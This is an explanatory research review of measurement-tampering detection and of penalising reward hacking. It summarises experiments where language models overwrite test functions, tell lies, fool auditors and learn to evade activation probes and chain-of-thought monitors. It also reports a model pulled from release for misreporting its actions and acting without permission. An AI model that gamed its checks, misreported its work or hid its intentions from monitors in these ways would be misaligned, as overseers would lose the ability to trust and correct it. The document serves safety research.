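The second dataset contains stories that GPT-4 wrote about an AI system with a profit target. Some of the systems plan to earn the money, while others plan to deceive the company's auditor, for instance with a fake copy of the bank's website. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what the auditor would conclude from the website, a call to the bank and the transaction records. The detector has to tell whether the money would really be in the account. The researchers included systems that earn real profits by hacking or forgery, so that a detector can't just look for suspicious words. The trusted stories are all in very simple English.

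The third dataset, text properties, is much more artificial. Each example contains a passage and a list of conditions, each with instructions for rewriting the passage if the condition holds. The instructions for the last condition call for expressions of joy, confident predictions and a disguised reference to a film. Three measurements check the rewritten passage for positive emotions, predictions and a film reference. Earlier conditions can cause similar changes, so all three measurements may be positive even when the last condition doesn't hold.

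In the fourth dataset, function correctness, the measurements are the results of tests on a piece of code. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first would pass tests that add 1 to 1 and 2 to 2, even though it gives the wrong answer for 1 plus 2. The trusted set contains only functions of at most four lines. This dataset is the closest to a problem that programmers already face, except that the model's input includes the tests.

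### How the techniques work

In most of the techniques, the researchers first train a language model to predict the measurements in both sets, then train a probe on its activations while leaving the model unchanged. A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.

The simplest approach is to train a classifier on the trusted set alone, adjusting either the whole model or only a probe. But "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements are positive" are either both true or both false in every trusted example, so the classifier could learn either rule and do perfectly in training. The second rule can't distinguish real positives from fake ones.

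*Probing for evidence of tampering* uses the attempts that failed:

1. Collect the untrusted examples whose measurements disagree. In the vault, disagreement is strong evidence that someone interfered with at least one of them.
2. Collect the trusted examples, in which nobody tampered.
3. Train a probe to tell these two groups apart, leaving out all other data.
4. Apply the probe to untrusted examples whose measurements are all positive, and treat those that resemble the first group as likely fakes.

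The probe never learns from successful tampering, so it depends on successful and failed attempts looking alike inside the model. According to Redwood's forum post *Benchmarks for Measurement Tampering Detection*, they sometimes do.

*Dirtiness probing* compares trusted positives with all untrusted positives, real and fake. Both kinds of untrusted positive are unfamiliar, but the fakes may be more so. If they are, the probe will classify them as untrusted with more confidence.

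*Probing after concept erasure* first removes information that can't help. Real and fake positives have the same measurements, so knowing that the measurements are positive doesn't separate them. The researchers average the activations over the untrusted examples with all-positive measurements, do the same for the other untrusted examples, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of activations. If n is that direction scaled to length 1, each list of activations z becomes

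z − (z · n) n

For a model with two activations and n = (1, 0), the pair (3, 2) would become (0, 2). The researchers then train a probe on the remaining activations from the trusted set. They hope the probe will rely on information about the diamond, since the simplest trace of the measurements is gone.

*Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the whole model. The model learns to predict each measurement on all the data. It also learns to predict whether all the measurements are positive, but this part of the training leaves out untrusted examples in which they are all positive. The model therefore never learns from successful tampering to predict that all the measurements are positive. If the training works as intended, that prediction will depend on whether the diamond is there rather than on signs that someone has faked the measurements.

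For comparison, the researchers trained a ground-truth probe on the correct answers for untrusted examples. A real designer wouldn't have those answers, but the probe shows how much information about the outcome a simple classifier can find in the activations.

### What the detectors achieved

On the diamond data, four techniques beat the simple baselines. The probe for evidence of tampering had an AUROC of 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* contradicts itself about how the techniques compare with the ground-truth probe. It says in the results section that none comes close, in a summary table that four do, and in the discussion that the techniques almost match it.

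A designer can't work out the false alarm rate from an AUROC alone, but can estimate it roughly by assuming that the scores of real and fake successes follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 that catches 95% of the fakes will also flag about a third of the real successes.

Even that could be enough for a penalty. Tampering in REALab could earn 300 times as much as honest work, but a fake diamond would earn only as much as a real one. If an unflagged apparent success earns 1 point and a flagged one loses 1 point, real successes average about 0.34 points and fakes −0.90. But fakes that escape the detector still earn the full point, so an agent that learned to produce only those would score higher than one that protected the diamond.

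Two further tests on the diamond data gave mixed results. The detectors did about as well on programs with hard actions left out of the training data, so they don't need an example of every trick. That is encouraging for anyone who can't list all the ways to tamper, although the same people wrote the new tricks and the old ones. In the other test, the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, and the results barely changed. This suggests that the model was mostly finding patterns in the generated programs without using what it had previously learned about code, which makes it less clear that the probes would find an understanding of tampering in a model that has one.

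On the stories, the probe for evidence of tampering did best, followed by dirtiness probing and probing after concept erasure. Exclusion fine-tuning did poorly, and some classifiers trained on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they rated fakes above real successes. The ground-truth probe was almost perfect. The paper is again inconsistent, since its results section says that no technique came close to that level, while its discussion says that some nearly matched it.

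The best technique, the probe, stopped working when the researchers added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor's findings would disagree and whether there would be evidence of tampering. The probe could now learn to predict whether the auditor would find evidence instead of whether anyone had tampered, and those answers differ when tampering succeeds. Christiano, Cotra and Xu had raised the same worry about a system that reports what its supervisors will believe. Training a whole new model to recognise evidence of tampering, without first training it to predict the measurements, worked much better, with an AUROC between 0.9 and 0.95 for some versions.

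The other two datasets were harder. On text properties, the probe for evidence of tampering clearly beat the baselines but remained well below the ground-truth probe. On function correctness, the baselines beat the more elaborate methods but remained far below the ground-truth probe.

There are at least two possible reasons for these failures. The models weren't very good at predicting the measurements, so they may not have represented the outcome clearly. Disagreement between measurements is also weaker evidence of tampering in these datasets, because an honest programmer's mistake can make a function fail one test and pass another. A probe trained on mixed results will therefore learn about ordinary bugs. The researchers don't know whether the failures reflect a real problem with their techniques or only the artificial data.

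### Later work on the benchmark

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, again used the diamonds and stories, this time to test a method that doesn't use the untrusted measurements. They trained two classifiers to answer correctly on the trusted set while disagreeing on the tenth of the untrusted examples where disagreement already seemed most likely. If this works, one classifier learns to recognise positive measurements and the other the diamond. The researchers could tell which was which because tampering in this dataset only makes a missing diamond look present, so the diamond classifier is the one that gives the negative answer when the two disagree.

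The new method came within 0.01 of the best AUROC on the diamonds and clearly beat the baselines on the stories. The best technique on both was still Redwood's probe for evidence of tampering, averaging 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. Daniels and colleagues give its earlier scores as 0.95 and 0.86. They suspect that small differences in how the measurement predictor was trained caused the improvement, and they warn against comparing the two sets of results directly. Since the probe's score on the stories rose by 0.1 for no confirmed reason, small differences between techniques probably don't mean much.

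By the same bell-curve estimate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.985 that caught 95% of the fakes would flag about 8% of real successes. These high scores come from the two datasets where the techniques had already worked. Daniels and colleagues did not rerun the tests on text properties or function correctness.

Their own method might still be useful against an agent that never leaves traces of failed tampering, since it doesn't need measurements that disagree. But it needs a minimum estimate of how often the two classifiers should disagree. The researchers assumed 10%, which was about the actual share of fakes. In their experiments on other image and text data, the method did poorly when they assumed more disagreement than the data contained. A designer facing an agent that tampers in one episode in a thousand would have to guess a much lower rate.

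EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update* describes language models trained to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob:". A simple anomaly detector used the models' activations to tell the two modes apart without labels, with an average AUROC of 0.95. The experiment did not involve measurement tampering, but it too required a detector to notice that a model had reached its answer in a different way.

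### When the agent leaves no failed attempts

Unlike the random checks described earlier, a detector that reads a model's predictions could let a supervisor reject a dangerous plan before anyone carried it out, because none of Redwood's techniques needs to run the plan or take the final measurements. This would matter most where a single action could do permanent damage. However, the predictions and the detector would both have to be very reliable, and they might fail together in the cases that mattered.

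The method still depends on a trusted set, which Redwood's researchers could build because they wrote the easy actions themselves and knew the correct answers. A designer would need real cases that people had checked and that were similar enough to the difficult ones for a detector to work on both. For the personal assistant, it isn't obvious which users could supply these cases, since any user who has talked to the assistant may already have changed.

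Someone other than the AI system may also try to tamper with the measurements. If a thief attacks the cameras and the system protects them, the activations may contain signs of attempted tampering even though the readings are correct. A penalty based on a probe for those signs could then penalise the system for protecting the cameras.

All the tampering in the benchmark came from templates or GPT-4, and no agent learned to avoid the detectors. If a probe were used as a training penalty, the agent would be under pressure to learn this. Training could also remove the data that the most successful technique needs. Its probe is trained on clumsy tampering attempts, which the agent would learn to stop making because it gets more reward when all its measurements are positive. Redwood's researchers suggest replacing these attempts with human-written examples of partial tampering. They also suggest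 training a copy of the agent with a smaller penalty for inconsistent measurements, so that it produces many failed attempts, in a separate environment where its tampering can do less harm.

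## What happens when language models are penalised for detected cheating?

Redwood's benchmark did not show what happens when the detector's output affects the reward an agent is trained on. Several teams have since tested this with language models. In some experiments the models almost stopped cheating, but in others most training runs still ended in cheating.

### A loophole in a coding test

In *Steering RL Training*, a project advised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, researchers trained the small language model Qwen3-4B on 992 programming problems from the website LeetCode. A function called run_tests, which the prompt mentioned by name, checked each solution. If the model's answer defined its own run_tests, that function replaced the real one. The researchers counted an answer as cheating if it passed only the test it had supplied. This is tampering in the strict sense, because the answer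 changes the program that scores it.

The learning algorithm, GRPO, has the model write 16 answers to each problem, then makes the ones that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. A correct answer earned 3 points, and correct formatting earned another 0.5. Training lasted 200 steps, with 256 answers per step.

Before training, Qwen cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. In every run without a detector, the model discovered the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps. After training, these models cheated in about 79% of their answers to new problems. In another 14%, they solved the problem correctly but replaced the test function anyway. Models trained without the loophole almost never cheated.

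The researchers used detectors in two ways. With a penalty, a flagged answer lost 3 points, as many as a correct answer earned. With screening, they dropped flagged answers from the training data, so the model learned nothing from them.

The researchers used five detectors. The first was perfect, since they could run the real tests themselves. The second and third used the first detector's labels with some flipped at random, which lowered accuracy to 90% and 70%. The fourth was a probe on the model's activations, trained on examples of this loophole and two similar ones. The fifth was a language model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose instructions listed overwriting the test function among the things to look for. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds.

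### Penalties and screening

With the perfect detector, cheating stayed at about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. Both groups of models also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, and the researchers aren't sure why.

A perfect detector has also helped with a larger model. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) studied models that learn to hack their rewards and then misbehave in other ways too. According to *Steering RL Training*, the study found that a penalty based on correct labels was effective against this wider misbehaviour.

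Among the imperfect detectors, higher accuracy did not always mean less cheating. With the 90% detector as a penalty, cheating rose sharply in one of the three runs and averaged 15% across them. The probe classified only 80% of answers correctly during training, yet models trained under its penalty cheated 0% of the time. In each of those runs, at most three of the roughly 51,000 training answers involved cheating. The judge was right only about half the time, but it caught 85% to 95% of the cheating, and using it as a penalty still gave some protection.

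Across all the detectors, cheating rose above 20% in four of the 15 screening runs and one of the 15 penalty runs. With so few runs, a gap this large would appear about one time in three even if the two methods worked equally well.

There is still reason to expect a penalty to suppress cheating better than screening, because a penalty pushes the model away from a flagged answer, while screening only stops the model from learning from it. When the researchers screened out every answer flagged by a perfect detector, the model still tried to replace the test function more and more often. The detector flagged an attempt only if the answer passed solely because of the replacement, so the other attempts stayed in the training data.

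Screening can also remove too much. In one run, the probe flagged more than half of the answers. This left few honest ones to outweigh the cheating it missed, and cheating soon made up most of what the model learned from.

However, screening did less damage to the model's coding. At the same detector accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with a penalty. Under both methods, models trained with less accurate detectors tended to be worse at coding (the correlation between accuracy and performance was 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties). Models trained with the judge learned much less than those trained with the probe or the perfect detector. When screening raises a false alarm, the model loses a useful example, and a penalty may also teach it to avoid harmless features of good code.

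The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which needs no detector. During training, a prompt encourages the model to exploit the loophole or presents doing so as acceptable. Once the prompt was removed after training, some models rarely cheated, but others had learned the cheating almost completely.

### Why accuracy was a poor guide

The researchers found no statistically significant relationship between a detector's accuracy and the amount of cheating. One reason is that accuracy combines false alarms and missed detections. When hardly any answers involve cheating, nearly all the errors are false alarms, so the probe's 80% accuracy in its penalty runs means that it flagged about a fifth of the honest answers. We can infer almost nothing from that figure about how much cheating the probe would have caught. The researchers suggest that the probe may have been detecting early signs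 of cheating, but they didn't establish this.

Chance probably mattered too. Most runs ended with either almost no cheating or a cheating rate between 40% and 60%, so an average over three runs depends heavily on whether one of them happened to reach the higher range.

The researchers also looked for signs that the models had learned to get past the detectors. In runs that ended in cheating, detector accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the first ten steps and the last ten. In the other runs it fell slightly or rose.

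This drop in accuracy is weaker evidence of evasion than it looks. Suppose a detector catches 80% of cheating and flags 5% of honest answers. Its accuracy is about 95% when nearly all answers are honest and 80% when all of them cheat. Accuracy can therefore drop by about 15 points just because cheating has become common, even if the detector catches each kind of cheating as often as before. The researchers also thought they had too few runs to draw a firm conclusion.

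### Longer training with less specific detectors

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied the same loophole again in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, with ten runs per condition, each twice as long. This time, most runs with a probe or judge penalty ended in cheating. Models trained against the judge solved only slightly more problems than before training, and models trained against the probe solved slightly fewer.

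The new detectors had less information about the loophole. The researchers trained the probe on data from outside the coding task, and the judge's instructions described reward hacking only in general terms. The judge was also a different model, Qwen3 235B.

Detectors with random errors did at least as well as the probe and the judge, even when they were no more accurate before training. The deterrence condition for separate routes predicts this, because random errors make every way of cheating equally risky.

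Wong and colleagues also measured evasion more directly than through accuracy, by giving the same answers to the original and trained models and comparing the probe's scores on their activations. Since the text was identical, any difference had to come from changes inside the trained model. At first, the models cheated in ways that the probe already missed. After cheating had become common, their activations changed too, and the probe's score fell by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

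A probe trained on examples from this exact task worked much better. The researchers trained it on examples from three runs without a detector, then repeated those runs using the probe to penalise cheating. Cheating did not break out in any of the repeated runs, and the probe's scores did not drift. The probe also suppressed cheating in seven runs with new random seeds, but its scores drifted by 0.32 in those runs. The low rate of cheating alone would not have revealed that the probe was becoming less reliable.

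Four language models were similarly accurate as judges before training, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during training, so testing them in advance didn't show which would stay accurate. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before answering helped Qwen but made GLM worse.

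The judges also shared some weaknesses. In three of the runs where the model trained against Qwen3 235B, Qwen3 235B's accuracy fell by 43%. The other three judges' accuracy on the same answers fell by 30% to 34%, although the model had never trained against them.

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to two other tasks. In one, a medical chatbot earned some reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the other, the model could earn more reward for a biography by filling it with invented details. The researchers lowered the detection thresholds, used easier problems, replaced the judge with a stronger one, and used the probe for screening rather than as a penalty.

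In the medical task, both detectors reduced the unwanted agreement to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biographies, the improved judge cut the rate of reward hacking by 86 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. The probe caught 68% of the invented details in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model trained. The researchers say that no method fully removed reward hacking without some loss of performance, even with these improvements.

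### How large the penalty has to be

The run that broke out under the 90% detector in *Steering RL Training* seems to have had too small a penalty. A cheating answer earned 3.5 points if the detector missed it and 0.5 if the detector caught it. The average was

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest answer that was wrong but correctly formatted earned 0.5. Cheating therefore earned no less than an honest failure when it was caught, and much more when it wasn't. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4 points instead of 3 would have brought the average for cheating down to −0.1, though it would also have taken more points from honest answers wrongly flagged as cheating.

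Honest attempts should still have scored higher than cheating on average. Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt was worth about 1.25 points when cheating usually takes off, because the model was then solving about 35% of the problems. But GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same problem. On a problem that the model can't solve, an honest attempt averages only about 0.2 points once false alarms are included, so cheating scores higher. By this arithmetic, the same is true of any problem that the model solves less than 20% of the time.

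This would help to explain why the model cheated less on easier problems. Without a detector, it cheated in every run on the standard problems, 20% of which it could already solve, but in only 60% of runs on an easier set, 49% of which it could already solve. Doubling the length of the runs on the easier set changed little.

Average reward doesn't fully explain how often the models cheated, though. With the 70% detector, cheating was worth about 1.4 points on average and honest work about 0.65, yet none of the three runs with this penalty in *Steering RL Training* exceeded 20% cheating. The low rates may have been due to chance, or 200 steps may have been too few for cheating to become common.

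In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the penalty. They encouraged their model, Qwen3-8B, to cheat by instructing it to make the tests pass by any means necessary. A solution that passed the visible tests earned 1 point, minus λ times the detector's score. The detector read the model's activations as the model wrote code, and had been trained on more than 130,000 labelled attempts at similar problems. The table shows the results over 120 training steps.

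| λ | Share of passing solutions that cheated | Share of attempts that passed honestly |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82–91% | 5–8% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 23% |
| 2 | 2–3% | 29–32% |
| 10 | 1–5% | 27–31% |

When λ is 0.5, a cheat that the detector flags with full confidence still earns half a point, while an honest failure earns nothing. When λ is 1, both earn nothing. Cheating almost disappeared only when a detected cheat scored clearly lower than an honest failure. Honest passes became several times more common under the larger penalties, so the model did not simply give up. Many of these solutions were still wrong. Only 16% to 17% of attempts were both honest and correct on hidden tests, compared with 3% to 6% without a penalty.

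A penalty can also be too large. Wong and colleagues found that stronger penalties suppressed cheating better but were accompanied by larger changes in the activations their probe read. When they doubled the weight of a graded penalty, in 40% of the runs the model learned to give only incorrect answers.

Jiang and colleagues also tried a much simpler detector based only on which words appeared in the finished files. Its AUROC fell from 0.96 before the model trained against it to 0.14 by step 240, far worse than guessing. At that point it scored 339 of 344 cheating solutions below 0.5, and cheating had returned to 46% of the passing solutions. The penalty was the largest in the table, so the detector's failure can't be explained by too small a penalty.

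A different simple detector, which used structural features of the code and tests, remained effective for the same number of steps, as did the detectors based on activations. With λ at 10, cheating stayed close to zero for 360 steps.

The detectors' training labels also mattered. A solution can edit a test and still fail because another test catches the bug. Detectors trained only on successful cheating often ranked these failed attempts as less suspicious than honest work. Training on all cheating attempts, successful or not, fixed this. That is useful for a penalty because a model that keeps trying to cheat may eventually succeed.

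### Lie detectors in preference training

A detector can also influence the reward indirectly, through the people who compare a model's answers. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) simulated a company with two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer a convincing lie to the truth, and expensive ones recognise lies. A lie detector checks the activations for each answer and sends suspicious answers to the expensive labellers.

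The researchers used 65,000 pairs of answers, each with one truthful answer and one contradicted by facts in the prompt. They gave truthful answers a value of 1, undetected lies 2 and detected lies −1, and these values determined which answer in a pair the simulated labellers were likely to prefer. The researchers trained a reward model on the labellers' choices, then used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO.

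The outcome depended strongly on how many lies the detector caught:

- With a detector that caught 95% of the lies in the dataset, the trained model lied in 8% of its answers.
- With one that caught 57%, it lied in 93% of its answers.

The change was abrupt. Once the detection rate fell below about 75%, more than 85% of the model's answers were lies.

With these values, the deterrence condition requires a detection rate above one third, which should have been enough if the detector had caught every kind of lie equally often. The detector's rate was 57%, so a typical lie from the dataset was worth only about 0.3 points, compared with 1 for the truth. The model lied anyway because it could write its own lies and learn which ones the detector missed. In tests after training, the models that lied almost always got past the detector they had trained against.

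The detector still gave many of these lies higher suspicion scores than it gave truthful answers. A lower threshold could have caught them, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

Two other conditions favoured honesty. One was strong regularisation, which penalises the model for moving far from its behaviour before this training. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, the model told undetected lies in around 90% of its answers when regularisation was weak, and lying fell towards zero as regularisation got stronger.

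The other was training with DPO, a method that learns from a fixed set of answer pairs instead of the model's own attempts. Models trained this way lied in less than 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates. DPO gives a model no chance to try out a lie and see whether it earns more reward, but it usually trains models less effectively than GRPO.

Cundy and Gleave recommend strong regularisation and detectors that catch more than 90% of lies. In their experiment, one detector caught 91% while flagging only 1% of truthful answers. The experiment was simplified, using a single dataset and a Llama model whose developers had already trained it to be honest. Cundy and Gleave are unsure whether the approach would work for much larger models, which might learn from fewer examples of successful lies. They also note that developers of reasoning models increasingly use weak regularisation.

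### Training the detector against an adversary

All these detectors stayed fixed while the model learned. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, from February 2026, first trains its detector against a model that looks for exploits. The method starts with a fixed reward model that was trained to imitate human preferences.

1. A language model called the Hacker trains to get high scores from the reward model. It also gains reward when the detector, called the Auditor, considers its answers genuine.
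2. The Auditor reads the reward model's activations and learns to distinguish answers that people preferred from suspicious answers by the Hacker. An answer is suspicious if it scores higher than the preferred one but differs from the rejected one in an unusual way.
3. The two take turns. At first the Auditor learns after every five updates to the Hacker, and later only when the Hacker is fooling it. A store of up to 1,000 earlier exploits keeps the Auditor from forgetting old tricks.
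4. The researchers freeze the Auditor and use it to train a new model. They multiply each answer's reward by the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine, raised to the power of 2 or 3.

The method multiplies the reward by the square of the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine, so it shrinks the reward instead of subtracting a penalty. A probability of 90% leaves 81% of the reward, and a probability of 20% leaves 4%.

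The researchers tested three kinds of reward hacking: sycophancy, where a model drops a correct answer because the user disagrees; padding answers; and gaming the tests in coding problems. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |
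| Gaming of code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |

The models lost little or nothing on the real tasks. Helpfulness was 78.6 compared with 79.2 under ordinary training, and the share of coding problems solved rose from 37.1% to 38.4%. Results for two other models were similar. The Auditor also seems to provide a benefit beyond the Hacker's examples, since retraining the reward model on those examples reduced gaming of the code tests only to 32.3%.

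The method performed worst on the scenario closest to tampering, where models still gamed the code tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning. The Auditor missed 5% to 9% of exploits and wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of genuine answers. The paper also reports AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.84. Those error rates would give higher AUROCs on the same data, so the two sets of figures must come from different tests.

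An Auditor also needs training on the right kind of exploit. One trained on sycophancy detected padding fairly well, and vice versa, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer between either of these and code gaming was not much better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.62.

Reward exploitation spread more easily than the ability to detect it. The sycophancy rate of a Hacker trained only on code gaming rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Wong and colleagues cite *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that models move from simple reward hacks to more complex ones. A detector trained on simple hacks may therefore face quite different ones later in training.

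### Why some models did better than the agent in REALab

Some of the language models did far better than the agent in REALab, which kept tampering despite the penalty. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

In REALab, tampering could earn hundreds of times the normal return, whereas a successful cheat in the coding experiments earned the same reward as a correct solution. A penalty of a few points could therefore outweigh the reward for cheating. The models could replace the tests but, unlike the agent in REALab, could not alter the penalty.

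The detector's initial recall, the share of tampering it catches, doesn't explain the difference. Cundy and Gleave show that recall can matter a great deal, but the REALab detector caught all the tampering in its test on a held-out agent, and its recall fell only once an agent trained against it. Jiang and colleagues' activation detectors stayed accurate as their model changed, while the accuracy of their word-based detector collapsed.

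Training length is a more plausible explanation. The REALab agent took about 100 million steps, with the detector judging its behaviour throughout. In *Steering RL Training*, each model received feedback on about 51,000 answers. The main comparison by Jiang and colleagues used 960 attempts per run, which gave the model far fewer chances to discover what a detector misses.

But short training can't be the whole explanation either. In the later experiments by Wong and colleagues, the models learned to get past the general-purpose probe within the first 200 steps, the full length of a run in the earlier study. A probe trained on examples of the loophole held cheating down for 400 steps. Both probes were used on the same model and task, so this is the best evidence that training the probe on the loophole made the difference.

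The REALab detector was also trained on examples of tampering, but they didn't include every way to move a block. In the coding task, every successful cheat involved replacing the same function, so a detector that recognised this replacement would catch nearly all of them.

This limits what we can conclude from the good results. A designer who knows that answers can replace the test function could prevent it, for example by loading the real function after the model's code, and would then hardly need a penalty. A penalty would be most useful against loopholes that nobody has noticed. The closest evidence on those comes from the probe and judge that were given no details of the loophole, which failed in most runs.

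## Should a detector shape training or only check its result?

A developer can use a tampering detector to penalize the agent during training, or keep the detector out of training and run it only on the finished agent. A penalty can remove tampering, but the agent may instead learn to evade the detector, and the developer then loses one way to discover tampering. A held-out detector keeps its accuracy better because training never rewards the agent for fooling it, but it doesn't improve the agent.

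After their own penalty failed, Uesato and colleagues pointed out that a detector could still help decide whether to deploy a system. Their detector caught the agent tampering in many episodes, so a developer who refused to deploy any agent that tampered would have rejected this one. A detector can justify rejecting an agent much more easily than it can deter tampering, because it only has to catch one method once, provided that people can confirm the alarm. Deterrence requires catching every method often enough that the penalties outweigh the gains from tampering.

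They thought an agent would be harder to deal with if it set off the detector early in training and later learned to tamper without setting it off. Detections would then fall to zero, just as they would if the penalty had worked.

### How much should zero detections reassure a developer?

Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025) gives a numerical example of the difference. Suppose that 90% of a developer's ideas for training produce a misaligned model, meaning one that doesn't pursue what its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a misaligned model that fails would pass after a small change that leaves it misaligned. If the developer runs the test only after training, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If training penalises failure, MacDermott expects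 the chance to be about 10%, the same as with no test, because training will probably make the small change.

The same arithmetic applies to tampering. These invented figures describe 1,000 training runs with and without a penalty. Without one, 400 of the agents tamper, and the held-out detector catches 95% of them in a large sample of episodes. With the penalty, only 200 agents tamper, but most have learned to avoid the detector, which now misses 80% of them. In both cases, the detector wrongly flags 10% of the honest agents.

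| | Detector held out | Detector used as a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that tamper | 400 | 200 |
| Tampering agents with no detections | 20 | 160 |
| Honest agents | 600 | 800 |
| Honest agents with no detections | 540 | 720 |
| Chance that an agent with no detections tampers | 3.6% | 18% |

Here the penalty halves the number of tampering agents but makes a clean result almost uninformative. Zero detections lower the developer's estimate of the risk from 40% to 3.6% if the detector is held out of training, but only from 20% to 18% if it is used in training. If the miss rate stayed the same, the penalty would have to reduce the number of tampering agents to 40 before a clean result was as reassuring as one from the held-out detector.

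The result depends heavily on the 80%, which a developer can't measure with the detector that the agent trained against. The 5% for the held-out detector is easier to influence, because it depends partly on how many episodes the developer checks. If an agent tampers once in 1,000 episodes and the detector has an 80% chance of catching each case, a check of 1,000 episodes has a 45% chance of finding nothing, and a check of 5,000 has a 2% chance. But if the detector never recognises the agent's method, checking more episodes doesn't help. Checking more episodes also produces more false alarms. At a rate of 1%, an honest agent would set off about 50 in 5,000 episodes, and people would have to review them all before the developer could report zero detections.

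### Penalising bad intentions in written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act or answer. A plan to cheat may appear there, so it is a good place to look for cheating.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when this kind of detector affects training. A monitor read the model's reasoning on coding tasks for signs of reward hacking, such as making the tests pass without writing the code they were supposed to check. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a review of the arguments, the model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning. This is very close to the case Uesato's team had worried about. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have overestimated how well the penalty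 worked.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on such signals "the most forbidden technique". He thinks developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the results of methods they use to inspect how the model produced it, because they will need those methods to detect misbehavior.

The experiment may overstate the danger for other kinds of monitor. Baker's team withheld the model's actions, including its code edits, from the monitor to study the effect on the reasoning alone. In a comment on the paper, Josh Levy argues that this made hiding the intention the easiest way to keep the reward. If the monitor had also seen the actions, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheating in both the reasoning and the actions.

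An Anthropic experiment gives him some support. Researchers trained Sonnet 3.7 to put hidden flaws into code without alerting a monitor. The model used its reasoning to do this when it faced a single monitor, whether that monitor read only the final code or both the code and the reasoning. When it trained against both monitors at once, its reasoning no longer helped it succeed without alerting the monitor that read the reasoning. However, Sonnet 3.7 is much weaker than the models developers train now, and a stronger model might be able to do this.

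Kaufmann and colleagues, in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, propose a more general account of when rewards for reasoning do harm. They divide the reward into a part that depends on the model's output and a part that depends on its reasoning. When the two conflict, training makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. They predict no such effect when the two parts are unrelated, and an improvement when they favour the same behaviour. A penalty for stated intentions to cheat conflicts with the rest of the reward as long as cheating is still rewarded, because the model can satisfy both parts by cheating without mentioning it. A reward for clear writing probably wouldn't create this conflict.

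### Training again after a failed check

The simplest way for a developer to replace a rejected agent is to discard it and train another, repeating until one passes. In the example with the held-out detector, 44% of agents fail, so the developer needs about 1.8 training runs on average. If the runs are independent, the agent that passes has a 3.6% chance of tampering, however many the developer discarded first.

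MacDermott illustrates why this isn't the same as training against the test. Alice wants to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, so she asks passers-by to translate one sentence and pays the first who can. Bob puts up a poster that announces the sentence and the prize. The first person to see it looks up the translation, whether or not they speak French. Alice learns something from her test because nobody could prepare for it.

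Retraining still selects for agents that the detector misses. Suppose 1,000 developers each train one agent. After the check, 20 of them have an agent that tampers undetected and 440 have no agent. If those 440 keep trying until they succeed, the number with an undetected tampering agent rises to 36. A reader's comment on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* makes the general point that restarting whenever the detector fires removes the detectable cases and leaves the honest and undetectable ones in their original proportion to each other.

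Real training runs are rarely independent. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that the same community comes up with the ideas behind them, and that successive runs may look almost identical to an outsider. One failure is therefore evidence that the next run will go badly too.

Suppose the developer doesn't know whether its training method is good or bad, and thinks both equally likely. A good method produces honest agents 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, so the average is still 60%. If the first agent passes the held-out check, the chance that it tampers is 3.6%, as before. If three agents fail and the fourth passes, the chance that the fourth tampers is 11%. This is because the method is about 98% likely to be bad after three failures, and a bad method produces more tampering agents, some of which pass the check.

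OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in September 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor in internal tests. The model was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Uesato's team also recommended refusing to release a system that fails its check. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning. But if the next model passes the same tests, that will be less reassuring than a first-time pass, because it will share a base with the model that failed.

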